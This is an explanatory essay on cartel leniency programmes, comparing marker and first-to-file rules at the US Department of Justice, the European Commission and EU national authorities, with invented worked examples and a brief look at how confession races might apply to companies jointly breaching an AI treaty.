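# Leniency markers and first-to-file races across several antitrust authorities, and what they imply for reporting breaches of an AI treaty

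## Why cartel members race to confess, and why there is more than one race

A cartel is a secret agreement among competitors to fix prices, rig bids or divide markets. Antitrust authorities fine the member companies, and in some countries courts also send the managers responsible to prison. Because cartels are hard to detect, most authorities now offer leniency, which reduces or cancels the penalties for a member that confesses and cooperates. Full leniency, or immunity, normally goes only to the first member to confess, so members race to be first. Most authorities let a company hold its place with a marker, a short filing that it completes later with evidence. There is a separate race at each authority, because confessing in Washington does not count as confessing in Brussels or Seoul, and a rival may confess there first.

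### What an authority has to find

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries, surveyed its members and a few other governments on cartel law. All 38 jurisdictions that answered treated cartel agreements as illegal even without proof that they had harmed the market (OECD, 2025). An authority therefore does not have to show that a price was too high, but it does have to show that competitors agreed on it. This is hard because buyers see only the price, and rivals can charge similar prices without ever having spoken to one another. The Swedish authority told the OECD that it had struggled to prove, to the standard courts require, that coordinated behaviour amounted to an agreement.

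Cartel members usually know they are breaking the law and take precautions. Hammond (2004), in *Cornerstones of an Effective Leniency Program*, a speech he gave as director of criminal enforcement at the US Department of Justice's Antitrust Division, listed some that his investigators kept finding, including code names, prepaid calling cards, falsified papers and incriminating documents hidden in attics. Nobody knows how many cartels escape detection. Lapenta (2023), in *The future of leniency programmes*, a background note for the OECD, cites European and American studies that estimate the undetected share is high and has barely changed for decades, though he warns that they rest on strong assumptions.

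Cartel members are the people who can prove their agreement existed, and authorities have come to depend on them. In a 2017 OECD survey that Lapenta cites, leniency applications accounted for about 80% of the cartel cases detected in the EU and for 45–55% in countries such as Canada, Germany, Korea and New Zealand. These shares don't cover undetected cartels. They may also partly reflect a choice by the authorities, since, as Lapenta notes, leniency cases take fewer staff than cases that investigators have to uncover themselves.

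### What the first confession is worth

In an example with invented figures, two firms have been fixing prices. The authority has no evidence yet, and a firm that it convicts pays a fine of 100. If both firms stay silent, the authority has a one-in-five chance of uncovering the cartel by itself, so each firm expects to pay 20. If only one confesses, it pays nothing and the authority uses its evidence to convict the other. If both decide to confess, only the first to do so avoids the fine, so with even odds each expects to pay 50.

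| Expected fines | B stays silent | B confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays silent** | A pays 20, B pays 20 | A pays 100, B pays 0 |
| **A confesses** | A pays 0, B pays 100 | A pays 50, B pays 50 |

A pays less by confessing whatever B does. If B is silent, A pays 0 instead of 20, and if B confesses, A pays 50 instead of 100. B faces the same figures, so both confess and expect to pay 50 each, although they would each have paid only 20 if both had stayed silent. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and the OECD (2022), in its yearly statistics on competition enforcement, uses that name for the position of cartel members under a leniency programme.

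The table leaves out the cartel's profit. Suppose each firm expects to earn another 30 if both keep quiet. Joint silence is then worth 30 minus 20, a gain of 10, and a firm that trusts its partner completely will not confess. If A puts the chance that B will confess at *p*, silence is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p* to A, and confession is worth −50*p*. The two are equal when *p* is one in six. Above that, A does better by confessing, even though A would have preferred the cartel to carry on. So the programme works largely through what the members believe about each other, and quite a small amount of suspicion is enough to make a firm confess.

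Hammond illustrates the race to confess with an emergency meeting of a five-member cartel where one member is absent. He may have confessed, or he may have missed his plane. The other four cannot tell, and each knows that the others are wondering the same thing.

His conditions for a programme that works are severe penalties, a real fear of detection, and rules clear enough for a company to predict its treatment. Each corresponds to a number in the example. If the fine were 10 instead of 100, nobody would give up a profit of 30 to avoid it. If the chance of discovery rises above three in ten, the expected fine exceeds the profit, and even a firm that fully trusts its partner does better to confess. The zero in the table must also be guaranteed. If prosecutors can decide after a confession whether to grant immunity, a lawyer cannot tell the client beforehand what penalty to expect.

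The vitamin cartel of the 1990s shows how much a company can gain by confessing first. American investigators had spent more than two years on vitamins, had uncovered price-fixing in some of the smaller products, and were getting leads about vitamins A, C and E. By Hammond's account, those leads drove the French company Rhône-Poulenc to seek immunity. A successful applicant under the American programme pays no criminal fine, while F. Hoffmann-La Roche paid $500 million and BASF paid $225 million.

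### Why the second confessor must pay

If the two firms had to choose simultaneously and only once, offering immunity to everyone who confesses would seem to work better, because the 50s in the bottom right-hand cell would become zeros and confession would look safer.

Real firms choose when to confess as well as whether to. Under a rule of immunity for all, A can stay silent, collect its profit, and confess the day after B does. The fine of 100 for staying silent disappears, because A confesses late and pays nothing. Neither firm has a reason to hurry, so the two could run the cartel until an investigation came close and then confess together. Neither would be fined for the overcharge, and firms could expect to escape fines for the next cartel too. Reserving immunity for the first confessor is meant to prevent this, because a firm that waits risks the fine.

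For decades, American officials have urged cartel members to be the first to confess. The U.S. Department of Justice speech *The Antitrust Division's Corporate Leniency Policy* (1999) opened with *Forbes* magazine's advice to price-fixers: "But hurry! Only one conspirator per cartel." According to the department's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Antitrust Division's Leniency Program* (2008), since replaced, some companies had lost their chance at leniency by a matter of hours.

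If only the first applicant gets leniency, a firm that knows it is too late has less reason to help, and the authority may need its evidence too. Most authorities therefore give later applicants a smaller reduction. Only Brazil, Costa Rica, Israel and the United States told the OECD that their programmes give later applicants no reduction, and these four reward late cooperation by other means, such as the lighter sentences that American prosecutors recommend to courts. A larger reduction for later applicants weakens the race for immunity. If the second firm in the example gets 30% off, it pays 70, and the advantage of coming first falls from 100 to 70. At 50% off, the advantage falls to 50.

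### From one programme to more than sixty

The United States had the first leniency programme. John Shenefield, the head of the Antitrust Division, announced it to a meeting of company lawyers in April 1978. Competition Policy International's *The U.S. Corporate Leniency Policy* (2019) records that they laughed nervously when they realised he was serious. Under this first policy, the Division could choose not to prosecute a company that confessed before an investigation began. The Division received about one application a year, and none of them exposed an international cartel.

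Discretion was one weakness. Another was probably that penalties were too small for immunity to be worth much. Hammond (2010), in *The Evolution of Criminal Antitrust Enforcement Over the Last Two Decades*, put the average corporate fine for an antitrust offence in fiscal year 1991 at a little under $320,000.

Anne Bingaman, who then ran the Division, announced a revision on 10 August 1993. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Antitrust Chief Announces Two Policy Changes* (1993) contains the new text, which changed the programme in these respects:

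- A company that met the conditions and confessed before any investigation had begun now received immunity automatically.
- A company could also qualify after an investigation had begun, under a stricter set of conditions.
- Where immunity was automatic, it also covered every director, officer and employee who confessed along with the company and went on cooperating.

Applications rose nearly twenty-fold, and Hammond credits the revision. But he ran the programme and had reason to favour it, and penalties were changing in the same years. Many defence lawyers doubted the new policy because the statutory maximum fine for a company was still $10 million. However, another statute allowed fines of up to twice the gain or loss that a cartel had caused, and in 1996 the food company Archer Daniels Midland paid $100 million for its part in two cartels. The American record therefore can't be used to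 separate the effect of surer immunity from that of much larger fines. The arithmetic above suggests that the effect of each depends on the other.

Other governments copied the idea, at first with the same flaws. Canada had a form of leniency from 1991 and the European Commission from 1996, but in Hammond's judgment neither was predictable enough to bring companies in. Canada rewrote its rules in 2000 and the Commission in 2002, which made the three programmes similar. Programmes then spread quickly. Hammond counted one jurisdiction with leniency in 1990 and more than 50 in 2010, and the OECD's database had 63 active programmes in 2020, most of which had started between 2000 and 2010. By 2024 every country that had signed up to the OECD's recommendation on cartels had a programme that gave total immunity to the first qualifying applicant. Of the 38 jurisdictions in the survey, 35 used markers.

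### One cartel, several punishments

An antitrust authority punishes harm to its own market. If five producers agree on a world price, buyers in the United States, the EU, Japan and Brazil all pay too much, and each authority can bring its own case under its own law. Fines also reflect harm to the local market. Hammond, for example, compares American and European fines relative to the sales the cartel affected in each jurisdiction. The same company can therefore pay several fines for what its managers regarded as one agreement.

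An authority can grant immunity only from penalties it has the power to impose. Under the American guidance of 2008, a leniency letter bound only the Antitrust Division, and other American prosecutors remained free to bring charges for other crimes, such as bribery. The letter could hardly have bound a foreign authority like the European Commission.

Cartel members appear to weigh the risk of punishment country by country. Hammond described cartels that operated in Europe and Asia but did not extend to the United States, even when it was their largest market, because the executives were afraid of prison there. The executives told him this themselves, and his investigators checked it. Companies probably weigh confession country by country too.

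With two authorities, a firm that confesses first to only one of them can end up worse off than if both firms had stayed silent. Suppose the same two firms, A and B, sell in two countries, each with a fine of 100 and a one-in-five chance of discovery. Ignoring profits, joint silence costs each firm an expected 40. If A confesses only in the first country, B learns of the investigation and quickly confesses in the second, where it gets immunity. Each firm then pays 100. A benefits from confessing if it can be first in both countries, which is why companies with sales in many countries try to file in all of them at once.

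A company that doubts it can be first to confess in every jurisdiction may decide not to confess in any. *The Decline in U.S. Criminal Antitrust Cases* lists this as one possible reason for the fall in American prosecutions, since growing fines in several jurisdictions weaken the incentive to seek leniency in any one of them. The chapter tentatively favours a more encouraging explanation, that enforcement has deterred cartels, at least among American companies.

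There are fewer races than countries harmed by a cartel, though, because some authorities lack the legal reach, evidence or staff to bring a case. At a session of UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development, one speaker cited the potash cartel as a cross-border agreement that could go without effective punishment despite clear evidence. A company has no reason to confess where it expects no case, so the races that matter to it are in places where it has sales and the authority has a record of imposing fines.

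An AI treaty could create a similar situation. Suppose several companies jointly breach it, for example by agreeing to hide a training run from inspectors. An international treaty body might verify compliance while national regulators enforced their own laws against the same conduct. A company that wanted to confess could go to a national regulator, the treaty body or both, and its partners could do the same in a different order. Someone would then have to decide whether a confession to one authority counted with another, and which company had been first.

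## The rules of one queue: markers at the US Department of Justice and the European Commission

An authority that rewards only the first company to confess has to decide how much a company must tell it to count as first. If it required the whole story at once, a company whose lawyers had just learned of the cartel would lose to one that had been preparing for weeks. But if a phone call were enough, a company could block its rivals without ever producing evidence. A marker is a compromise that holds a company's place in the queue but lapses unless the evidence follows in time. The US Antitrust Division and the European Commission both use markers, but their rules differ enough that a company can meet one authority's requirements and fail the other's.

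### The American rules since 2022

The Division did not change its 1993 policy until April 2022, when it rewrote the text and published a much longer set of questions and answers. Price and Burnham (2022), two Division officials, admit in *Antitrust Division Updates* that years of speeches had confused people about how the Division would apply the written policy, and that lawyers had begun parsing officials' remarks to find out.

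The Division has since reissued both documents. As of its April 2025 update, the Department of Justice's web page for applicants, *Leniency Policy*, listed a policy text dated March 2024 and questions and answers dated January 2023. The Division judges each application by the version in force on the day the applicant received its marker.

On 10 March 2026 the Justice Department adopted a single policy for companies that report their own crimes, except in antitrust, where the Antitrust Division keeps its separate leniency policy (Sidley, *U.S. DOJ Implements Uniform Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Framework*, 2026).

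### Asking for a marker in Washington

A company's lawyer starts by writing to a dedicated email address or leaving a voice message. Under the Department of Justice's *Antitrust Division Leniency Policy and Procedures* (2022), the applicant must then do these things:

- report that it has found some information or evidence that it committed a criminal antitrust violation, and describe the general nature of the conduct;
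- identify the industry, product or service precisely enough for the Division to check whether leniency is still available;
- give its name.

An applicant can get a marker without being sure that it broke the law. In its 2017 guidance, the U.S. Department of Justice gave the example of a lawyer who holds a compliance talk, after which an employee mentions overhearing a conversation about possible price-fixing. The Department considered that enough for a marker, but not a lawyer's report that the client had received a subpoena and wanted time to find out whether it had done anything wrong.

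The 2022 answers kept the threshold low. A law firm's summary on JD Supra quotes the advice to apply at the first indication of wrongdoing, "no matter how slight". The Division may want more detail if it already has information about the conduct or is investigating the industry.

Before 2022, a lawyer could sometimes get a marker without naming the client. These anonymous markers might last two or three days, enough time to check a few facts first. Under the 2022 answers, an applicant must identify itself, and according to the summary on JD Supra, the Division appears to have ended the anonymous marker. A company therefore can't hold its place anonymously while its directors decide whether to apply.

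If the marker is available, the Division confirms it, and nobody else can get one for the same conspiracy while the applicant holds it.

### What the Division already knows

What the Division calls leniency is always full immunity, and the conditions depend on how much the Division knew when the company came forward.

A company can qualify for Type A leniency if, when it reports, the Division has received no information about the cartel from anyone and has not begun an investigation. Otherwise it needs Type B leniency, which is available only while the Division lacks evidence that would probably lead to a lasting conviction of that company. The company must also be the first to qualify, and the Division must decide that leniency would not be unfair to others, considering the offence, the company's part in it, the company's criminal record and how late it applied. Employees who cooperate are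 protected automatically under Type A, but only at the Division's discretion under Type B.

Both types require a confession from the company itself, not just from individual managers. The company must also cooperate throughout, do its best to compensate the victims and improve its compliance programme. A company that coerced others into the cartel, or was clearly its leader or originator, cannot get leniency.

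An informant can push a company from Type A to Type B leniency before any rival has confessed. This has probably become more likely, because the Division now pays rewards to whistleblowers, which gives employees another reason to reach it before their employer does. The law firm Axinn's *Conspiracy Theories Newsletter 2026 Edition* (2026) describes a "frenzy" of tips and counts 100 new investigations in 2025. Officials maintain that the rewards do not displace the leniency programme, according to Koenig's *New Whistleblower Program Adds 'Bit More Stick,' DOJ Says* (2026).

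The department is more forgiving of companies that report other corporate crimes after a whistleblower does. According to Mondaq's *U.S. DOJ Releases New Uniform Corporate Enforcement Policy*, such a company can still avoid prosecution if it reports promptly and within 120 days of receiving the whistleblower's internal complaint. The 2022 antitrust policy has no comparable fixed grace period.

### The duty to report promptly

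Since April 2022 a company must also report the cartel promptly after discovering it. Under the 2022 answers, discovery normally means the date on which the board, a company lawyer (in-house or external) or a compliance officer first heard of the conduct. The company may take time for a preliminary internal investigation, and the Division takes the company's size and complexity into account, but the company has to prove that it was prompt. If it confirms that it took part in a cartel and then waits to see whether the Division opens an investigation, it is ineligible for either type of leniency. It does not gain time by refusing to look into a report that has reached its lawyers.

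The rule targets companies that delay confessing until an investigation comes close. In the Department of Justice's press release on the change, *Antitrust Division Updates Its Leniency Policy*, Division head Jonathan Kanter warned boards and their lawyers against "sitting on their hands".

The rule also discourages late confessions, because a company whose lawyers have known about a violation for a year has little to gain by confessing in Washington. If it believes it has missed its chance, it may do better to keep quiet. Whether the early confessions the rule encourages outnumber the late ones it deters is an empirical question, and the answer depends on how strictly the Division reads "promptly".

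Price and Burnham give two reasons for the change. The first is that good corporate citizens report crimes when they find them. The second is that reporting a cartel before leaving it helps investigators. The 1993 policy told a company to end its part in the cartel promptly, but a member that suddenly stops coming to meetings warns the others. If it instead reports the cartel and keeps attending, its employees can record the other members for the prosecutors. Price and Burnham add that a company legally withdraws from a conspiracy by reporting it to the authorities, so its managers can attend the next meeting without the company rejoining the cartel.

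### Perfecting, extending and losing an American marker

The 2022 policy sets no fixed length for a marker. The 2017 guidance described 30 days as common for an initial marker, especially where the Division was not yet investigating. The period depended on how many employees the lawyers had to interview, how many documents they had to read and where the documents were. The Division could extend it if the company showed it was making an honest effort to finish.

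A company perfects its marker by supplying enough information for the Division to give it a conditional leniency letter. By then it must admit to a crime, not just report a suspicion. Under the 2017 guidance, a company generally failed if it argued that an agreement might be inferred from its behaviour but could not produce an employee who would admit to it. Since 2022 it must also show, before getting this letter, that it has remedied its conduct and dealt with its future antitrust risk. The final letter normally comes only after the investigation and any prosecutions are over.

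The Division has rarely prosecuted a leniency applicant. Price and Burnham count more than 570 markers and one later prosecution of an applicant, which the Division brought after finding that the company had continued in a cartel it claimed to have left. This suggests that the Division acts in good faith, but the count of prosecutions leaves out companies that never perfected their markers and lost their place without being charged.

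### Scope

A marker protects a company only for conduct within the marker's scope. The scope includes the products, territories, period and kind of conduct. The Division bases it on the facts the applicant provides when requesting the marker.

Those facts often change. Suppose a company reports price-fixing in one product and its lawyers then find that the same cartel covered a second. Under the 2017 guidance, the Division widens the marker if the company concealed nothing and also meets the conditions for the wider conduct. If the cartel turns out to be smaller than the company reported in good faith, the Division narrows the marker.

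If the company's lawyers discover a separate conspiracy, the company needs another marker, and a rival may already hold it. Whether two products belonged to one cartel or two can therefore decide who gets immunity. An applicant has an incentive to describe one large cartel, but it needs facts to support that description.

### Asking in Brussels without giving a name

The Commission's rules are in its Leniency Notice of 2006. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) on Leniency* (2022) explains how its officials apply the Notice. A lawyer's first contact is the Leniency Officer in the Commission's competition department, and the lawyer can approach the officer without naming the client in several ways:

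- **Informal discussion.** The lawyer describes the conduct and asks whether it would count as a secret cartel. The lawyer does not have to name the companies or even the sector.
- **Availability check.** The lawyer names the product and asks whether immunity is still open. The lawyer must first promise that, if it is, the client will immediately apply for immunity or for a marker.
- **Hypothetical application.** The company, still anonymous, states the sector, the territories and the estimated duration of the cartel. It also lists in detail the evidence it would hand over on an agreed date. If the Commission finds the list good enough, the company discloses the evidence and receives immunity, so long as the evidence matches the list.

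The promise attached to the availability check discourages companies from asking just to find out whether anyone has confessed. If immunity is still open, then probably nobody else has, and a company that could learn this without obligation would know that it was fairly safe to continue the cartel.

### The Commission's marker

A company must identify itself to get a marker. According to *Cartels 2025* (Kmiecik, Burton and Gordley, 2025), its request must give its name and address, the other cartel members, the products and territories affected, how long the cartel lasted and what its members did. The company must also disclose any applications it has made or may make to other authorities, and explain why it needs a marker instead of applying in full immediately.

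The Division requires less than this at the outset. It asks for the names of other members when it needs them to tell whether leniency is available or how much a marker should cover.

Since 2019 most applicants have filed through the Commission's online platform. The company's lawyers type the confession directly onto a Commission server and cannot copy or print it. This leaves no copy on the applicant's computer, which is meant to prevent customers who sue the company for damages from obtaining the confession.

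The Commission can refuse a marker, but its standard policy is to grant one whenever the conditions are met. It has recently given companies about a month to supply their evidence in most cases, and sometimes longer for international cartels, though Kmiecik and his co-authors describe the usual deadline as under a month. The Commission may extend the deadline if the company can show progress. If the company supplies its evidence in time, the Commission treats the evidence as if it had arrived on the day it granted the marker.

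An applicant for immunity must give the Commission evidence that allows it either to carry out targeted inspections or to prove the infringement. Evidence that proves the infringement qualifies only if the Commission did not already have enough to prove it. The Commission usually sends a successful applicant a letter granting conditional immunity shortly before the inspections, and makes the immunity final when it issues its decision against the cartel.

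Being first doesn't guarantee that the Commission will open a case. It may conclude that the conduct does not justify an investigation, or that national authorities are already dealing with it. An applicant to the Commission can therefore also protect itself with short filings at the national authorities.

### Keeping immunity in Brussels

The applicant must cooperate fully and must not have destroyed evidence. It must leave the cartel immediately, unless the Commission wants it to stay for a while so that the other members do not become suspicious. It must not tell anyone except other competition authorities that it is applying.

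The European Commission reports that it has withdrawn conditional immunity only once, in a case about Italian raw tobacco, after the company Deltafina told other cartel members about its application before the inspections. A company that coerced others into joining or staying in a cartel cannot have immunity, but the Commission has never rejected an immunity applicant on that ground. Leading a cartel does not by itself disqualify a company.

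The Commission's rules also do not require a company to report a cartel promptly on discovery. A company can in principle wait a year after its lawyers find the cartel and still be first, but it risks someone else, including an informant, reporting sooner. The Commission warns that immunity may no longer be available once a whistleblower has reported the cartel. Schulz and Dionnet (2025) note in *EU*, a guide to cartel law, that the Commission, unlike the US Department of Justice, does not pay for tips.

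### Coming second in Brussels

A company that learns immunity is no longer available can withdraw its evidence or ask for a reduced fine. If it withdraws the evidence, the Commission may still use its investigative powers to get it. A company cannot get a marker for a reduction. The Commission ranks companies in the order in which they provide evidence of "significant added value", which may differ from the order in which they applied. It measures the value of evidence against what it already holds, so a company's notes of a meeting are worth less a month later if another company has handed over its own notes in the meantime.

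The first company to meet this standard receives a reduction of 30–50%, the second 20–30%, and any others up to 20%. Within each band, the Commission considers how early the company came forward and how much its evidence helped.

In practice the Commission has been generous. In its decisions under the 2006 fining guidelines up to September 2022, 74% of companies in the first band received fine reductions of at least 40%, and 84% of those in the second received at least 25%. Applicants failed to reach the standard of added value in only three cases under the 2006 Notice, partly because they had not cooperated genuinely or had failed to disclose their own participation.

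A later applicant can also receive partial immunity for new evidence. If it is the first to provide compelling evidence that the cartel lasted longer than the Commission thought, for example, the Commission ignores the extra years when it calculates that company's fine.

At the European Commission, if the immunity applicant breaks the conditions and loses its place, no other company moves up, so the first company in the reduction bands stays there. This removes a reason for the second applicant to try to discredit the first.

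By the Commission's count, leniency under the 2006 Notice had saved companies €16 billion in fines by 2022, including €10 billion for immunity applicants. The Commission imposed €15 billion in fines over the same period, so leniency cancelled about half of what it would otherwise have fined cartel members.

| | Antitrust Division | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| First contact | Dedicated email address or voicemail | Leniency Officer or online platform |
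| Contact without a name | No anonymous marker since 2022 | Possible before a marker request, but not for the marker itself |
| Who can hold a marker | One company per conspiracy | The immunity applicant only |
| Information needed at first | Some evidence of a crime, the industry or product, the applicant's name | Name, other members, products, territories, duration, conduct, other applications, reasons for needing a marker |
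| Usual first period | 30 days was common under the 2017 guidance | About a month, sometimes longer for international cartels |
| Perfected when | The company has given enough for a conditional leniency letter | The company supplies the evidence needed for immunity by the deadline |
| Prompt reporting after discovery | Required since 2022 | Not a condition of immunity |
| Leader of the cartel | Excluded | Eligible unless it coerced others |
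| Later applicants | No fixed reduction | 30–50%, 20–30%, up to 20% |

### One company, two queues, the same day

Three invented companies, Norrin, Halden and Vesk, make ship coatings and have fixed prices in the United States and the EU. On a Monday, a Norrin sales manager tells the company's lawyer about the price-fixing meetings, which the lawyer had not known about. At 3 p.m. on Tuesday in Brussels (9 a.m. in Washington), Norrin's lawyers contact the US Department of Justice and the European Commission.

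In Washington they give Norrin's name, identify the product as ship coatings and explain that a manager has described meetings with competitors about prices. The Division has no marker on file for this cartel and has heard nothing about it. It gives Norrin a 30-day marker.

In Brussels, Norrin's lawyers ask the Leniency Officer whether immunity is still available for ship coatings, and promise that their client will apply at once if it is. Immunity is no longer available because Halden, which sells mostly in Europe, obtained a marker there the previous Friday. Halden had not yet sought one in Washington, so Norrin is first there and second in Brussels, although it contacted both authorities on the same day.

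Norrin promised to apply only if immunity was available, so the promise does not bind it now. But it can guess that another member has confessed and that inspections may follow, so it decides to seek a reduction. It cannot get a marker for a reduction, so its lawyers have to find useful evidence quickly. If Norrin's fine would otherwise be €100 million, being the first to add significant value reduces it to €50–70 million. If Vesk learns of the case and hands over a full set of meeting notes while Norrin is still interviewing staff, Norrin falls into the second band and pays €70–80 million, even if it applied before Vesk.

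Halden's lawyers call the Division on Thursday and find that first place is already taken. The Division has no set band of fine reductions for a company that comes second. Such a company can plead guilty and hope that its help will earn a smaller fine. Under the 2022 answers, it may also sometimes avoid a conviction if it has an effective compliance programme, found the misconduct and reported it promptly. Halden now has immunity in Brussels and faces prosecution in Washington, where Norrin will be a witness against it.

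Suppose instead that Norrin's in-house lawyer had written a memo about the meetings fourteen months earlier. Norrin's eligibility in Brussels would not change. In Washington, Norrin would have to prove that it reported promptly, and it would probably fail. Its marker would then lapse without leading to a leniency letter. Halden might have a second chance there if the Division did not yet have enough evidence to convict Halden and accepted that Halden had reported promptly.

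The cartel's next meeting is ten days away. The Division may want Norrin's manager to attend and record it, while the Commission expects an applicant to leave the cartel immediately unless the Commission agrees otherwise. Norrin's lawyers need an answer from both authorities before the manager attends.

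## The European network's rules: summary applications from 2006 to the ECN+ Directive

Halden's marker in Brussels protects it only from fines by the European Commission. Since 2004, the national competition authorities (NCAs) of the EU's 27 member states have also had the power to enforce EU cartel law. If the Commission decides not to pursue the ship-coatings cartel, the Polish or Spanish authority can take up the case and fine Halden, even though Halden confessed first in Brussels.

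The Commission and the national competition authorities (NCAs) divide cases through the European Competition Network (ECN). According to the European Commission's *Transposition of Directive 2019/1* (2024), the Commission typically investigates agreements that affect competition in three or more member states, and an NCA is usually well placed to act on agreements with substantial effects in its own territory. Because both criteria allow exceptions, a company that confesses cannot be sure which authority will handle its case. If the Commission formally opens proceedings, the NCAs lose their power to apply EU cartel law to that case, and a company's place in a national leniency queue no longer matters. If it does not, several NCAs may investigate. Even within the EU, an application to one authority does not count as an application to another.

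A careful company therefore applied to every authority that might act. For a cartel in ten countries, that could mean eleven full applications, most of which nobody would use. The extra applications told each NCA that a case existed and let it decide whether to take it. But they took up a lot of the company's and the authorities' time, and by 2005 there was concern that differing rules and procedures might discourage companies from confessing to cross-border cartels.

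### A short form for the national queues

In February 2005 Neelie Kroes, the EU's competition commissioner, called for ideas about a one-stop shop for leniency. The network discussed letting one authority's decision bind all the others, but thought it unworkable. On 29 September 2006 the heads of the authorities instead endorsed the ECN Model Leniency Programme, a common template for national leniency rules that included a new procedure called the summary application.

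A company using this procedure applied in full to the Commission and gave the NCAs a short description of the same cartel, in writing or orally. An NCA that received a description confirmed that the company was the first to file there and held the company's place in the queue, without granting or refusing immunity. The European Commission's *Competition* (2006), a set of questions and answers published with the programme, likens this to an "indefinite marker". Unlike the holder of an ordinary marker, a company with a summary application did not have to supply anything more unless the NCA asked for it.

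The 2006 procedure was open only to companies seeking immunity, and only for cartels that concerned more than three member states. In 2012 the network removed the first restriction, allowing companies seeking a reduced fine to file as well, and published a standard form. This matters because a company that comes second at the Commission may still be first at the Spanish authority. The Dutch authority, now called ACM, likened the expanded system to an "EU one-stop-shop".

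Under the European Competition Network's *ECN Model Leniency Programme* (2012), a summary application gives the same details of the company, the cartel and any other leniency applications as a marker request to the European Commission. It also names the member states where the evidence probably is. Its scope must be identical to that of the application to the Commission. A summary application protects only what it describes, so if the company later tells the Commission about an additional product, for example, the network advises it to consider updating every national competition authority too.

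Until an NCA decides to act, the company has to assist only the Commission with the investigation, and the Commission decides when the company must leave the cartel. Inside the EU, the company therefore avoids contradictory instructions like those Norrin could receive from Washington and Brussels. Each NCA still requires the company not to destroy evidence or reveal its application. If an NCA asks for information to help it decide whether to take the case, the company must answer fully and quickly or lose its place with that NCA.

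### Why the Model Programme did not bind

The Model Programme was a template for authorities' own programmes. No company could apply under it, and it gave companies no legal expectation that an NCA would follow it. The authorities promised to use their best efforts to align their programmes with it, but some had no power to do so because other national bodies set the rules. An authority could also treat applicants more generously than the model provided for.

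National programmes therefore changed at different speeds. In 2006 only 19 of the 25 member states had a leniency programme. According to a summary on JD Supra, the 2012 changes would take effect only when each authority had written them into its own rules. Some differences remained. The model denied immunity only to companies that had coerced others, but Germany and Greece noted in the 2012 text that their programmes also denied it to a cartel's sole ringleader. A sole ringleader that had coerced nobody could therefore be eligible for immunity in Brussels but not in Athens for the same cartel.

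### What the ECN+ Directive made compulsory

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1* (2018), known as the ECN+ Directive, turned much of the model into rules that member states had to write into national law by a deadline, a step known as transposition. In the preamble, the European Union argues that marked differences between national programmes leave companies unsure whether they will get immunity, which weakens their reason to confess. The Directive also makes every company eligible for immunity unless it coerced others, which overrides rules such as those on ringleaders in Germany and Greece.

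Article 21 requires every NCA to be able to grant markers to companies that want immunity. The company explains what made it suspect a cartel and supplies, where available, much the same information as in a summary application. As at the Commission, the authority may refuse a marker, and evidence submitted by the deadline is treated as if it arrived on the date of the marker. Member states may also offer markers to companies seeking only a reduced fine. France and Germany have done so, while Italy offers them only to immunity applicants.

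Article 22 requires NCAs to accept summary applications from a company that has already applied to the Commission about the same cartel, even if only for a marker. That application must cover more than three member states. Each NCA ranks the company by when it received the summary application, not by when the company applied to the Commission, so a rival can still get ahead in Warsaw if it files there before the company does, even if the company has already filed in Brussels.

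The NCA checks whether anyone else has already applied about the same cartel. If nobody has, and the form is complete, the NCA must tell the company so. The Commission then acts as the company's main contact while it decides whether to pursue the case. In the meantime, the NCA may ask only for clarification of the items on the form.

An NCA can demand a full application during this period only in exceptional circumstances, when it strictly needs one to settle what the case covers or which authority should take it. According to the preamble, NCAs should use this power "very rarely". The 2012 model had let an NCA demand the full application whenever it decided to act.

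Once the Commission tells the NCAs that it will not pursue all or part of the case, the company can apply to them in full, and each NCA may set a reasonable deadline. A full application that meets the deadline counts from the date of the summary application if the summary application covers the same products, territories and duration as the application to the Commission, including any updates to it (Article 22(6)). The company is responsible for reporting changes, and the NCAs can check through the network that the two applications match. The Directive does not specify whether a product added later counts from the original date or from the date of the update.

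### When the Commission drops part of a case

Suppose Norrin, Halden and Vesk fixed the price of hull coatings in Denmark, Greece, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain, and the price of tank linings in Greece, Poland and Spain. When Halden gets its marker in Brussels on Friday, it knows only about the hull coatings. That afternoon it files summary applications in Denmark, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain, but not in Greece, where it sells little. All four authorities confirm that it is first.

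Two weeks later Halden's lawyers learn about the tank linings. They add the linings to the application in Brussels and update the summary application in Spain, but they overlook Poland. The week after that, Norrin applies to the Commission for a reduced fine, with evidence on both products, and files summary applications in all five countries. The Greek authority replies that Norrin is the first applicant there.

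Six months later the Commission decides to pursue the hull coatings and leave the tank linings to the NCAs. When it opens proceedings on hull coatings, the NCAs lose their power over that part of the case, so Halden's failure to file in Greece does not hurt it on that part. The Greek, Polish and Spanish authorities all take up the tank linings. Each gives the companies 30 days to apply in full, and both companies meet the deadline.

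| NCA | What Halden had told it about tank linings | Probably first for tank linings |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | Updated its summary application before Norrin filed | Halden |
| Poland | Nothing, because its summary application covered only hull coatings | Norrin |
| Greece | Nothing, because it had not filed | Norrin |

Halden is ahead of Norrin in Spain whether the tank linings count from the original Friday or from the update. In Poland, Halden's summary application does not match its application to the Commission, so it can't use the earlier date under Article 22(6). The Polish authority would have good grounds for ranking Norrin first because the condition refers to products, though Halden could argue that both products belonged to one cartel, which it was the first to report.

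Halden was the first to confess to the Commission about both products, but it still faces fines in two countries. The Directive requires each country's maximum fine to be at least 10% of a company's worldwide turnover, so losing a place in the leniency queue can be expensive even in a small market. Norrin, which was second to confess to the Commission, can now get immunity in Poland and Greece if its evidence is good enough.

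The tank linings affected only three countries. If they had been a separate cartel, neither company would have had the right to use summary applications for them, and each would have needed a marker or full application at every NCA.

### How the member states have carried it out

Member states had until 4 February 2021 to transpose the Directive into national law, and 22 of the 27 missed the deadline. The other five, Denmark, Germany, Hungary, Lithuania and the Netherlands, notified the Commission of their measures on time or shortly afterwards. The Commission opened infringement proceedings against the 22. By December 2023 every member state except Estonia had transposed the Directive, and the Commission had taken Estonia to the EU's Court of Justice, where the case was still pending in November 2024.

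In its report that month, the European Commission found that all member states now had leniency programmes with uniform rules and procedures. Some had introduced markers and summary applications for the first time. But in a few member states, which the Commission did not name, the law still did not stop an NCA from asking for further information after a summary application, or did not limit early demands for a full application to exceptional cases, or both. Companies there may have to do work for the NCA that the Directive meant them to do only for the Commission. The Commission also found gaps in the protection of applicants' staff under Article 23.

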